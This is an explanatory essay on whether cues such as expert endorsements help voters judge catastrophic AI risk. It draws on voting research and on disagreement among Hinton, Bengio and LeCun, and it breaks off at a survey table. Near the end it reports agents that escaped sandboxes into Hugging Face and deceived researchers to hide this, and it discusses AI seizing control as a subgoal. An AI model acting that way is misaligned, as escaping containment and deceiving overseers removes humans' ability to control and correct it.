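# Do information shortcuts work when experts disagree about AI risk?

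## What information shortcuts are and what it means for one to work

An information shortcut, or cue, is a simple signal, such as who supports a proposal, that a person uses instead of studying the proposal. People use a cue when they vote for a water bond because the local paper recommends it, or worry about artificial intelligence because a famous computer scientist does. Political scientists have studied the use of cues since the 1940s, mostly in elections, where people who know little about policy still have to choose.

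Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It is a hard case for information shortcuts because famous computer scientists give opposite advice about it. Whether shortcuts still help depends on why people rely on them and on what counts as help.

### Why it can make sense not to study

In *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) applied to voting the ordinary economic rule that people should gather information only while the next piece is worth more than what it takes to get, which is mostly time. Voters gain when the right party wins instead of the wrong one, but a voter's own study brings that gain only if a single vote decides the election, which almost never happens in a large electorate. Downs concluded that most citizens are ignorant of politics for good reason and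 not out of apathy. This is rational ignorance, which means not learning about an issue because one's own vote or opinion is too unlikely to change the outcome to justify the effort.

In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used state-by-state forecasts from a week before the 2008 US presidential election to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the result. For the average voter, it was about 1 in 60 million. In the four states where a vote was most likely to be decisive, including Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million.

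Take a voter with Colorado's odds who thinks one candidate's AI policy would cut her own chance of dying in a catastrophe by one in a thousand. If she values her life at $10 million, that candidate's victory is worth $10,000 to her. Suppose also that ten hours of reading, at $20 an hour, would raise her chance of picking the better candidate from 60 to 80 per cent. Then:

- expected gain: 1/10,000,000 × $10,000 × 0.2 = $0.0002
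- cost: 10 × $20 = $200

She would spend $200 to gain a fiftieth of a cent. Downs allowed that she might study anyway because she enjoys it, expects an extremely close race, wants to sway other voters, or wants to lobby. He also saw that all citizens would gain from a well-informed electorate, but each gets that benefit whether or not they do any of the reading, so each leaves it to the others.

The calculation changes a great deal if the voter cares about other people. If each of 300 million Americans has the same $10,000 stake, the better candidate is worth $3 trillion and the voter's ten hours are worth $60,000. Gelman (2024), in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, points out that rational people need not be selfish. The philosopher Toby Ord supports the argument with a short proof in *Casting the Decisive Vote*. Ord assumes only that the forecast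 of a candidate's vote share has a single peak. On the side of the 50 per cent line without the peak, the probabilities can only rise towards the centre, so a tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side. That side has n/2 possible results, where n is the number of voters, and their total probability is at least the underdog's chance of winning. The probability of a tie is therefore at least 2 × (underdog's chance) / n, or 1 in 5n if the underdog's chance is 10 per cent. The chance of deciding the election shrinks with the size of the electorate, but the number of people who benefit grows with it, and the two roughly cancel. Ord warns that the result does not carry over neatly to two-stage elections such as the US presidential election, where a Californian's vote counts for far less.

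In *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, written for the 2004 election, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that even a perfectly selfless citizen would do more good by giving the hours spent learning about politics to charity, since the chance of casting a decisive vote is "vanishingly small". But a small chance isn't enough to establish this, because the benefit of a better outcome is multiplied by millions of people. Charity might still do more good, but someone would have to show that case by case.

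The least certain number in the example is the 0.2 gain. Ten hours with a voter guide may well improve a choice about a sales tax. If specialists have spent careers on AI risk and still disagree, it's less clear that ten hours of reading would move a beginner from 60 per cent to 80, or at all. That doubt gives even a public-spirited person a reason to look for a shortcut, which Downs did not consider.

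### Choosing well on little information

Downs noticed that people pick up some political information without extra effort, from conversation, the newspaper at the barber's or the car radio. The political scientist Samuel Popkin (1991) built a theory on this in *The Reasoning Voter*. He used the term "low-information rationality", popularly known as gut reasoning, for the way people combine such information with past experience, news and campaign messages. More broadly, the term refers to the view that people with little knowledge can still choose sensibly by relying on cues. People can infer a lot from a small cue because they fill in the rest from what they already believe. Popkin acknowledges that parts of the theory were untested conjecture.

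Much of the evidence people use for information shortcuts comes from daily life. In the chapter *Acquiring Data*, Popkin points out that a student benefits more from spending a week choosing a law school than from spending it studying trade policy, even if trade policy matters more to the student's future. But the same student learns something about the economy just by buying petrol. When the price jumped in 1979, four-fifths of Americans cut back on petrol, and nobody had to study the economy to know that something was wrong with it.

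Catastrophic AI risk has no equivalent of the petrol pump. Using a chatbot gives a person a fair idea of what AI can do today and very little idea of whether a much stronger system would stay under control. Somin makes the same complaint about every issue that voters never meet in ordinary life. Take away experience, and what remains of Popkin's toolkit is mainly other people's judgement, which comes in several forms:

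- An endorsement cue is the known position of a person or group on a proposal. A cyclist backs a new street plan because the cycling club does.
- Expert opinion is the judgement of someone with special knowledge. Patients take a medicine on a doctor's word without knowing all the conditions under which it is harmful, an example that the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins use in a release from their university, UCSD (1998).
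- A party cue is the known position of a political party or its leaders on an issue. It works like a brand. Time magazine compared picking a president to picking a breakfast cereal: nobody can taste them all, so the shopper buys the usual one.
- An intermediary is a person or body that passes expert judgement to the public, such as a journalist, a campaign group or a scientific panel. On a family scale, it is the cousin who is a nurse and explains what the surgeon meant.
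- A summary panel is an intermediary that boils many judgements down to one document, as a consumer magazine does with washing machines. The shortest summary is a consensus message, a statement of what share of experts hold a view. Toothpaste advertisements about nine dentists out of ten are the familiar case.

None of these shortcuts entirely removes the need for judgement. Somin's main objection to cues from opinion leaders is that followers must pick a leader and then check that leader's performance, and both tasks require the knowledge they were trying to do without. Somin is arguing for smaller government and so has an interest in a pessimistic answer, but the difficulty is real, and it is worse when the potential leaders contradict one another.

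### Three tests of success

People who say that cues "work" may mean any of three things.

In one sense, called emulation, a shortcut works if it leads people to choose as they would if fully informed. Lau and Redlawsk (1997), in *Voting Correctly*, proposed this as a more realistic standard than democratic theory's model citizen, who follows politics closely. They defined a correct vote by the voter's own fully informed interests, and most votes in their experiments were correct. *Time*, describing their work, put the figure above 70 per cent. Lupia's study of a Californian vote on insurance used a similar test. Emulation is especially attractive because researchers can test for it without deciding which policy is best.

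Accuracy is a separate test, which requires a belief to match the facts. A voter can pass the emulation test and fail this one if she gets the unemployment rate badly wrong but backs the candidate she would have backed had she known it. Results also depend on how much error the test allows. Popkin credits about half the electorate with knowing the unemployment rate, allowing an error of one or two percentage points. Somin cites a survey from the 1992 election in which the public's average estimates of unemployment and inflation were about twice the true rates. Nobody can yet check whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so for now accuracy can be tested only on smaller questions, such as what experts believe or what a bill contains.

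A person is well calibrated when their confidence matches the strength of the evidence. This is easy to check for a weather forecaster, because it should rain on about seventy of every hundred days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. There won't be a hundred AI transitions to count, so the check has to be rougher. Suppose two people hear the same professor call AI harmless. One shifts from unsure to mildly reassured, and the other becomes certain. Both now lean the same way, but the second has treated one opinion as proof, even though a professor of equal standing might have said the opposite.

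Cues may even make this worse. According to Wikisum's *Popkin*, a weak source consisting of anonymous student notes, Popkin's book includes the observation that people grow more confident when all their information points one way, although their judgements are then probably more likely to be wrong. If so, someone who follows only one side of the AI argument would feel most certain when their evidence is most selective.

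### When the informed disagree

To judge whether a shortcut helps a voter emulate an informed choice, researchers need something to compare the voter's choice with. They can't observe what the voter would do with full information, so they often look at what well-informed people with similar interests do. Suppose ninety out of a hundred such people support a law to license large AI models. A voter who follows a cue and supports the law agrees with ninety of them, compared with an average of fifty for a voter who tosses a coin, so the cue is useful.

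If a hundred informed people split evenly, someone who follows a cue agrees with fifty of them, but so does someone who tosses a coin or always ticks the first box on the ballot. In general, if a share *s* of the informed say yes, the advantage of following a cue to yes over tossing a coin is *s* minus one half, which is zero at an even split. Emulating the informed then no longer identifies a single right choice, and it can't be used to tell good cues from bad ones because every choice passes the test.

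The test can still work when informed people disagree because they want different things, as employers and unions do over wages. Each voter can copy the informed people who share their aims, so the test works within each group. Some of the argument over AI is like this, since people differ in how much they value the benefits that caution would delay. But hardly anyone on either side wants a catastrophe. A good part of the disagreement is over how likely one is and what would prevent it, and sorting experts by their values does not resolve that part.

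The other way to keep the fully informed voter as the standard is to take "fully informed" literally, as knowing everything, including how AI turns out. Then there may well be a single right choice for each person. An experimenter who invents two candidates can tell participants everything about them. Nobody can do that for the future of AI, so there is no perfectly informed voter for a layperson to copy or a researcher to survey.

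Earlier writers allowed for disagreement among the well informed. Downs held that a well-informed majority would force governments to follow the policies that serve it, "assuming that there is a consensus among the informed". Somin is otherwise harsh on voters, but he accepts that when well-informed people clearly disagree about a policy's effects, supporting or opposing it is not in itself a sign of ignorance.

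That leaves calibration as the main standard for whether a shortcut works. It has a weakness too, because experts disagree about how strong the evidence is. It can't tell a layperson whether to put the risk at 2 per cent or 20, but it does count against near-certainty in either direction based on one endorsement. Nor does it require everyone to settle on fifty-fifty, because experts can disagree about the size of a risk while all thinking it is small.

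### Settled issues and open disputes

A settled issue is one on which nearly all relevant experts agree about the main facts. Unanimity isn't required, because at least one professor dissents on almost any subject. If 97 experts in 100 agree, two picked at random will disagree about 6% of the time, compared with 48% if the experts split 60 to 40. When a broadcaster invites one guest from each side, the two cases look the same to the audience.

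One question about a subject can also be settled while another is still open. For example, it is settled that smoking causes lung cancer, but not how heavily cigarettes should be taxed, which is only partly a question for experts. Anyone who calls an issue settled or disputed therefore has to say which claim they mean and whose opinion they are counting.

Even the most eminent AI researchers disagree about catastrophic AI risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could lead to human extinction and want governments to act. LeCun dismisses the fear. Experts' estimates of the risk range from near zero to near certainty, and their advice ranges from halting development to pressing ahead.

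## How an endorsement can stand in for knowledge

In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. Premiums were high and rising, and the state legislature was deadlocked over what to do. Insurers, trial lawyers and consumer activists spent more than $80 million giving voters conflicting advice. Party labels were little help because the two big parties did not line up behind particular measures.

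| Measure | Main backers | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | Trial lawyers | Discounts for good drivers |
| Proposition 101 | A single insurer, Coastal | Limits on lawyers' contingency fees |
| Proposition 103 | Consumer activists, with Ralph Nader | Discounts for good drivers, ban on redlining |
| Proposition 104 | The insurance industry | No-fault insurance, limits on lawyers' contingency fees |
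| Proposition 106 | The insurance industry | Limits on lawyers' contingency fees |

Under no-fault insurance, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries, whoever caused the crash. People then have less reason to sue, which helps insurers and hurts trial lawyers. A contingency fee is the share of a payout that a lawyer keeps for winning a case, so the insurers were also targeting their opponents' income. Redlining means charging people more, or refusing to cover them, because of the neighbourhood they live in.

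The insurance industry spent more than $65 million, the trial lawyers $15 million and the consumer activists $2 million. Only the activists' measure, Proposition 103, passed. The insurers disguised their part in the campaign by passing money through organisations that looked like consumer groups, so anyone who wanted to know where the industry stood had to work out which groups it was funding.

### Who voted like the well informed

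In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) used an exit poll to ask voters which of the ballot measures would bring in each of four policies, such as no-fault insurance, and whether they knew the insurance industry's position. He then compared three groups: voters who did well on the policy questions and knew the industry's position, voters who did badly but knew its position, and voters who did badly and didn't know it. Binder, Boudreau and Kousser (2011) explain in *Shortcuts to Deliberation?* that Lupia assumed voters, who have to buy insurance, would see the industry's interests as contrary to their own.

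On Proposition 103, the votes of poorly informed people who didn't know the industry's position differed from those of the well-informed group by 49 percentage points. For poorly informed people who did know it, the gap was less than one point. Lupia concluded that the shortcut had let poorly informed voters emulate relatively well-informed ones.

A political scientist who went back to Lupia's data 25 years later found a problem with the quiz. It had four questions with five possible answers each, so there were twenty boxes, seven of which should have been ticked. Lupia gave a point for each correct tick and each correct blank, and counted ten points as high knowledge. But voters could leave a box blank either because they thought the answer was wrong or because they didn't know. In principle, a voter who left every box blank could have scored 13, while one who admitted not knowing got nothing.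 In a simulation, 56 per cent of people who guessed at random, within reason, ended up in the high-knowledge group. The figure for real voters was 71 per cent, which isn't much better.

The corrected scale adds a point for each right tick, subtracts one for each wrong tick and ignores blanks. With a threshold of two points, about half of the real voters count as well informed, while someone guessing has only a 5 per cent chance of being counted as such. The table shows the gap in percentage points between poorly informed voters and well-informed voters who knew the industry's position.

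| Measure | Knew the industry's position (original scale) | Did not know it (original scale) | Knew the industry's position (corrected scale) | Did not know it (corrected scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

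The near-perfect match disappears, but the cue still makes a large difference on every measure. Knowing the cue seems to have mattered more than knowing the facts in the quiz. On the corrected scale, people who did well on the quiz but didn't know the industry's position were 8.0 to 29.2 points from the benchmark. They were further off on all five measures than people who did badly but knew the position. This comparison is a little fragile, because it reverses on Proposition 103 if the bar for doing well is three points instead of two.

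Lupia's well-informed voters knew which measure contained no-fault insurance, but they may not have known what it would do to premiums. They and the other voters who knew what the insurance companies wanted may have voted alike simply because they disliked those companies, without working out the consequences. Voters who recognized what the insurers were trying to hide probably also paid more attention to the campaign in other ways, and an exit poll can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of being the kind of person who notices it.

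Group averages can hide mistakes too. If ten people vote yes when their own preferences favor no, and ten others make the opposite mistake, the average is still correct. Michael Binder's 2008 exit polls in California avoid this problem by comparing each person's vote with that person's stated preferences. One set of ballot measures concerned agreements to allow more slot machines on tribal land, and the two sides spent more than $170 million on it. According to Binder and colleagues, voters were ten percentage points more likely to vote in line with their preferences if they knew that Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger backed the agreements and felt that he represented people like them. Among the least informed, the difference was fourteen points. On two measures about abortion and same-sex marriage, where most people already knew what they wanted, voters who knew the main endorsers' positions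 were five points more likely to vote in line with their preferences. The difference was a little over seven points for the least informed.

These gains are useful, but much smaller than the 1988 figures might lead one to expect.

### Whom it makes sense to believe

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), Lupia and Mathew McCubbins tried to work out in general when a person should take someone else's word. Lupia (2004) sets out the theory in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*. In it, a voter has to choose between two options and isn't sure which is better for her. A speaker, who is free to lie, tells her that one is better or worse than the other. She isn't sure whether he wants what she wants or knows anything about the matter.

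Lupia and McCubbins show that, with nothing else to keep the speaker honest, he can persuade her only if she thinks it more likely than not that they have interests in common, and only if she thinks there is some chance he knows the answer. A simplified version of their model shows how the two perceptions combine. Suppose she starts at fifty-fifty on whether a measure would help her. A speaker who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if he doesn't, and a speaker who doesn't know is equally likely to say either thing. Let *c* be the chance, in her view, that he shares her interests and *k* the chance that he knows the answer. If he recommends the measure, her confidence that it would help her should be:

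½ + *k* × (*c* − ½)

If she is sure that he knows the answer and 80 per cent sure that he is on her side, her confidence rises to 80 per cent. If she thinks there is only an even chance that he knows, it rises to 65 per cent. It stays at 50 per cent if she is sure he knows nothing, or if she thinks he is as likely to be an opponent as a friend. The effects of his knowledge and his friendliness multiply, so no amount of one can make up for a complete lack of the other.

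A listener can't reliably learn from a probable opponent by doing the opposite of what he says, because an opponent who expected this would change his advice. She would then learn nothing from his words, although she might still learn from his actions.

People often explain trust by a speaker's reputation or ideology, but Lupia argues that these matter because people use them to judge knowledge and common interest. He and McCubbins tested the idea in a survey of 1,464 people about spending on new prisons. They told some respondents that Rush Limbaugh, a conservative talk show host, supported or opposed the spending, told others the same about Phil Donahue, a liberal host, and mentioned no host to the rest. They also asked how much the host knew about the issue and how often the respondent agreed with him. Lupia takes the results to show that perceived knowledge and trust are fundamental,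 and that shared ideology has its effect through them. But respondents rated the host after hearing his position, so some may have rated him highly because they already agreed with it.

When a voter can't tell whose side a speaker is on, outside forces can make up for it. Lupia and McCubbins discuss three:

- A penalty for lying makes a false statement expensive. A witness in court may want the jury to reach the wrong verdict, but perjury carries a prison sentence.
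- Verification is a chance that someone will check the statement and replace it with the truth, as a barrister tries to do in cross-examination or a newspaper in a report on campaign advertisements.
- Costly effort means that the speaker has to pay to say anything at all. People rarely spend $65 million on a vote they don't care about, so the insurers' budget alone told Californians that the industry had a lot at stake.

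Costly effort is the weakest of the three as a guide to the truth. It shows how much an outcome matters to the speaker, but the voter still has to work out whether what benefits the speaker also benefits her.

### Being persuaded and being right

The conditions for persuasion all concern what the listener perceives, so a swindler who seems knowledgeable and friendly meets them as well as an honest expert does. The listener will choose well only if her perceptions are correct or she already knew enough to choose without help. In the UCSD release, Lupia and McCubbins say that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", which a person can lack even when thoroughly persuaded.

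They demonstrated the difference in a laboratory, where participants earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly. An adviser told them heads or tails, and the experimenters paid the adviser for the participant's success in some trials and for the participant's failure in others. Sometimes a hidden die roll determined whether the adviser had seen the coin, or whether the adviser would gain from the participant's success or failure. When participants knew that the adviser shared their interests, they followed the advice and did substantially better than chance. A large enough penalty for lying, or a high enough chance that the advice would be checked, had a similar effect. But in some trials the theory predicted that people would follow the advice without choosing any better, because an adviser who probably shared their interests might not.

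Campaigns have a reason to exploit voters' reliance on endorsements. Just before California's 1998 election, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues went to a farmers' market in Santa Monica and showed voters a mailer recommending how to vote on candidates and ballot measures. One version addressed Democrats and ended with an attack on Republicans, and another addressed independents and dropped the partisan language. Both made the same recommendations, which followed the Democratic line. Binder and colleagues report that the mailers raised agreement with the recommended positions on ballot measures by twenty percentage points among independents and five among Democrats. People were more inclined to follow the version that looked nonpartisan, so the independents were persuaded partly by its heading.

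Real elections are harder to interpret. In 1991 Tom Foley, the popular Speaker of the US House of Representatives, campaigned against a measure in Washington State to limit how long legislators could serve. Voters had favoured it at first, and many people credited Foley with its narrow defeat. A year later he was busy with his own re-election, and a similar measure passed easily. Foley may have explained a real drawback of term limits to the voters, or he may have talked them out of something they wanted in order to keep his job, and the result would have been the same either way.

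In his doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia (1991) found that when voters lack full information, the result matches what a fully informed majority would want only if there are enough opportunities to take cues from credible participants. Without certain kinds of information, rational voters can vote for the outcome they like least, and interests with enough money can take advantage of this.

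### What happens when the endorser's motives are less clear

Nobody knows how a tossed coin will land, so the experiments with coins couldn't show whether an endorser helps the ignorant more than the knowledgeable. Cheryl Boudreau replaced the coins with maths problems from the SAT, a US university entrance test, and published the results in 2009 as *Closing the Gap*. Her doctoral thesis, *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?* (Boudreau, 2007), gives an earlier version. The participants in the thesis were 369 undergraduates whose SAT scores she had collected beforehand.

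Students had a minute for each problem. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank. One group worked alone. In the others, an endorser who had seen the correct answer told everybody which of two options to choose, and could lie. Boudreau paid some endorsers 50 cents for each student who got the problem right. She paid the rest 50 cents for each student who got it wrong, but they faced either a penalty for lying or a chance that their advice would be checked. Everyone knew the rules. The table shows average earnings per problem, out of a possible 50 cents. Low scorers had between 450 and 620 out of 800 on the SAT maths test, and high scorers had at least 740.

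| Endorser | All students | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13¢ | 7¢ | 25¢ |
| Shares the students' interests | 42¢ | 36¢ | 42¢ |
| Opposed, $15 penalty for lying | 39¢ | 36¢ | 43¢ |
| Opposed, $5 penalty | 10¢ | 6¢ | 19¢ |
| Opposed, $1 penalty | 17¢ | 13¢ | 23¢ |
| Opposed, certain check | 39¢ | 43¢ | 42¢ |
| Opposed, 90% chance of a check | 25¢ | 25¢ | 27¢ |
| Opposed, 70% chance | 16¢ | 18¢ | 15¢ |
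| Opposed, 50% chance | 23¢ | 26¢ | 25¢ |
| Opposed, 30% chance | 8¢ | 2¢ | 15¢ |

An endorsement largely stood in for knowledge when the endorser had a clear reason to tell the truth. Low scorers who received one earned five or six times as much as low scorers who worked alone, and the gap between their earnings and those of high scorers was no longer statistically significant.

The $15 penalty worked because an opposed endorser would always lose money by lying. Even fooling all eleven students earned the endorser only $5.50, a net loss of $9.50 after the penalty, while telling the truth cost at most $5.50. With a $5 penalty, a lie that fooled everyone earned a net 50 cents, so students had to guess whether the endorser would lie. On average, they did no better than students with no endorser.

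The benefit didn't always shrink as the safeguards weakened. Students did better with a 50 per cent chance of a check than with a 70 per cent chance, and better with a $1 penalty than with a $5 one. Some groups had only thirty or forty students, so the exact order probably means little. The contrast between clear and unclear motives is much more reliable. Boudreau also found that two weak safeguards together helped more than either did alone, but adding a weak one to a strong one made no significant difference.

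The design makes endorsements in general look more reliable than they are, because the endorser always had the right answer and students had to worry only about honesty. An endorser in politics can be honest and still be wrong.

### Who has the right cue, and who can use it

Outside the laboratory, cues fall well short of making up for missing knowledge. In *Uninformed Votes* (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels used surveys from the six US presidential elections between 1972 and 1992 to estimate how each person would have voted if fully informed. He based the estimates on the votes of better-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. Presidential elections are full of cues, starting with the party labels on the ballot. If these cues had made up for missing knowledge, the estimates should have matched how people actually voted.

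On average, a person's probability of voting for a given candidate differed by about ten percentage points from the estimate for the same person with full information. These errors did not cancel out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost two points better.

Bartels's method assumes that informed and uninformed people with the same age, race, income and other such traits want the same things. If people who follow politics closely also have different values, some of the ten points reflect that difference rather than ignorance. Still, Bartels's result contradicts Lupia's less directly than it might seem to. Lupia's encouraging result was about voters who knew one particularly revealing fact. Many voters in 1988 didn't know it, and their votes differed greatly from those of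 informed voters. Bartels averaged over everyone, including people who had missed the useful cue or followed a poor one.

In a 2001 study, Richard Lau and David Redlawsk, whose work on correct voting supplied one of the standards for judging shortcuts, ran a mock presidential campaign on a computer, which let them record the information each participant chose to look at. They tracked five shortcuts: a candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, poll standing and appearance. Almost everyone used them at times, especially when the choice was complicated. Relying on shortcuts generally made people who knew a lot about politics more likely to vote correctly, but it made novices less likely to do so.

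An endorser closed the gap between strong and weak participants in Boudreau's experiment, while shortcuts widened it in Lau and Redlawsk's campaign. The most likely explanation is that Boudreau told her students exactly what the endorser stood to gain, whereas voters in a campaign have to know that already. A trade association's endorsement of a candidate is of little use to a voter who has no idea what the association wants. Binder and colleagues report a similar finding from Sara Hobolt's study of Norway's 1994 referendum on joining the European Union. Voters could act competently on party endorsements without detailed knowledge of the EU, as long as they had a basic knowledge of where the parties stood on it.

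People can rely on an endorsement instead of studying a proposal, but they still need to know about the endorser. This is usually worthwhile, because it is easier to learn that insurers want higher profits than to read five insurance bills. Lupia points out that legislators, who face hundreds or thousands of bills, also decide on most of them by relying on committees, civil servants and experts.

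### When endorsers oppose one another

The endorsers of 1988 disagreed as sharply as AI researchers do now. Trial lawyers backed one measure and consumer activists another, while insurers spent heavily promoting their own. Voters could still learn from the dispute without deciding who had the better arguments, because they only needed to know what the insurance industry wanted and to assume that drivers wanted something else.

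They were in effect doing the opposite of what an opponent recommended, which should not work if the opponent can change his advice. But they relied on the industry's interests rather than its words. The insurers could quickly rename a front group, but they could not so easily stop wanting limits on lawyers' fees. An opponent's known interest is as good a guide as a friend's, and opponents with a lot of money are easy to notice.

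Open opposition between endorsers can make their cues clearer. *Clearer Cues, More Consistent Voters* (Levendusky, 2009) used experiments to show that when party leaders are further apart, ordinary people see more clearly where each party stands and adopt more consistent attitudes. The effect was small, and consistent attitudes are not necessarily correct, but the finding suggests that disagreement among endorsers doesn't always confuse the public.

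Not knowing which endorser is which does ruin the cue. In another part of her thesis, Boudreau gave students two experts who both knew the answer to a maths problem. One earned money when students got it right and the other when they got it wrong. Students knew that the experts were adversaries but couldn't tell which one was on their side. The friendly expert told the truth in ten trials out of twelve and the hostile one in three out of twelve. The students therefore received plenty of true information but hardly benefited from it. They earned 19 cents a problem, compared with 13 cents for students working alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

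If the friend always tells the truth and the opponent always lies, a student who starts with no idea of the answer can follow the expert she thinks is her friend. She will be right exactly as often as she identifies her friend correctly. Two experts who contradict each other will help her almost as much as the answer sheet if she can do that nine times in ten, but she will do no better than guessing if she can do it only half the time.

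Penalties and checks on the experts helped students here too. When both experts faced a $15 penalty for lying, the hostile one told the truth in eleven of twelve trials, and students earned 43 cents a problem, compared with 11 cents for students who did the same problems alone. When both experts were certain to be checked, students earned the full 50 cents. Boudreau addresses the result to supporters of citizens' forums, who often assume that hearing from a balanced panel of opposing experts will inform people. Her experiments suggest that balance is not enough unless something also discourages the experts from misleading people.

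Some disputes about AI resemble the one in 1988. If a bill would make developers pay for safety tests, a voter who knows what its opponents stand to gain or lose can learn something from their opposition. Anyone can also check what the bill says, so an endorser who misdescribes it runs some risk of being caught. Endorsements can therefore still help voters with questions like these, even when endorsers disagree.

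The size of the catastrophic risk is a different sort of question. The insurers and activists of 1988 wanted different things, but hardly any AI researcher wants a catastrophe. So in the formula above, *c* is high for both sides, and the problem is *k*, the chance that either side knows the answer. Penalties for lying don't help, since neither side is lying, and checking their claims would require someone who already knows the answer.

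## What AI experts agree and disagree about

On 12 October 2026, Yann LeCun told journalists in Seoul that an AI takeover of the world was just science fiction (Park, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"*). The next day, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter that called for a global organisation to decide how securely developers must contain AI models capable of hacking, and to keep a record of failures (Constantin, 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Someone who knew only this about the three Turing Award winners might think they now disagree about everything.

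The three researchers disagree about some claims much more than others. Before using any of these researchers as a cue, a listener needs to know which claims they disagree about most, and whether most other researchers' views are close to one of theirs or somewhere in between.

### Where the three prize-winners contradict each other

Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent. LeCun told Forlini (2026) that he isn't worried about this "at all", so he and Hinton contradict each other on how likely a catastrophe is. Forlini's article is headlined *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, but LeCun used the words "zero concerns" about a series of hacking incidents, not about extinction.

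Bengio's position depends less on how likely he thinks disaster is. In September he said that humanity was "losing control" of AI and that the destruction of humanity was "one extreme" among the possible results (*'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP*, RTL Today, 2026). In May he said that even a 1 per cent chance of something going very badly wrong was unacceptable to him (*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours, 2026). Someone who thinks LeCun is nearly right about the odds could therefore still agree with Bengio about what to do.

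Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objects that Hinton's figure is "not grounded on science". His objection has some merit because there are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, but it applies equally to a figure of zero.

Hinton and LeCun disagree less than they seem to about how a catastrophe might happen. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which Hinton imagined an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best way was to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But even a smart and benevolent system might take control away from humans, because control helps with getting things done. Hinton calls steps like this subgoals, which an AI works out for itself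 to reach the goal it was given.

Hinton and LeCun have both commented on a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, programs that can act on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hinton pointed out that the agents, whose task was to exploit a software flaw, had learned to work together and had deceived the researchers to hide what they did. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off computer environments that were supposed to hold them.

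These accounts are largely compatible. Hinton also says that today's systems mainly pursue whatever goal people give them. The two men disagree about whether better engineering would keep a far more capable system under control. LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable", while Hinton expects that an AI much smarter than its makers would often take over.

They also disagree about timing. LeCun considers large language models, the technology behind chatbots, a dead end, and left Meta to build a different kind of AI (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In Seoul he said current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that an AI with superhuman powers can't appear suddenly, because progress comes gradually in many fields. Hinton doesn't think superintelligence has arrived either. But he believes AI is close to developing its own successors without human help, which could make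 progress very fast (Kennedy, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, 2026). In September he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures.

LeCun says current AI mostly repeats what humans already know, except in mathematics and software development. That is a large exception, because those skills are much of what an AI would need to design a better AI.

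The experts' clearest conflict over policy is about speed. LeCun opposes slowing down. Hinton told the *Atlantic* that regulation should act like a car's steering wheel and not like its brakes, although two months later Kennedy put him firmly in the camp that wants to slow down. Bengio wants treaties and international institutions like those for nuclear weapons, and Hinton wants independent evaluators to test AI models, which he compares with the way the US government checks the safety of medicines. LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Airlines can't fly passengers in a jet that no regulator has certified, so if he means the comparison literally, he is not far from Hinton on testing.

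Each side has other well-known supporters. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, spoke alongside Hinton at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, summarized their message as a three-year alarm about AI outsmarting human control. A month earlier, Jerry Kaplan, a veteran of the field, argued against the "doomers" when he spoke to Lehmann (2026) for *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*.

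Even one researcher can give the public mixed signals. In January, Fortune (2026) described Bengio's outlook as more optimistic, three years after he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how to fix the problem. In November, CBS News ran the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. He may well believe both that a safe design is possible and that companies are not waiting for one, but someone who saw only one of the headlines would misunderstand his view.

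### How likely other experts think a catastrophe is

Journalists rarely seek out a researcher who thinks the risk is 4 per cent, so interviews give a poor picture of the field. Surveys give a better one, although they have their own problems.

The largest survey to ask for a probability is now mostly of historical interest. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. The group ran the survey again in 2024, but its 2025 *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

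The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, as well as members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In a small survey from February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety gave their estimates before a summit on threats to humanity's survival.

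| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
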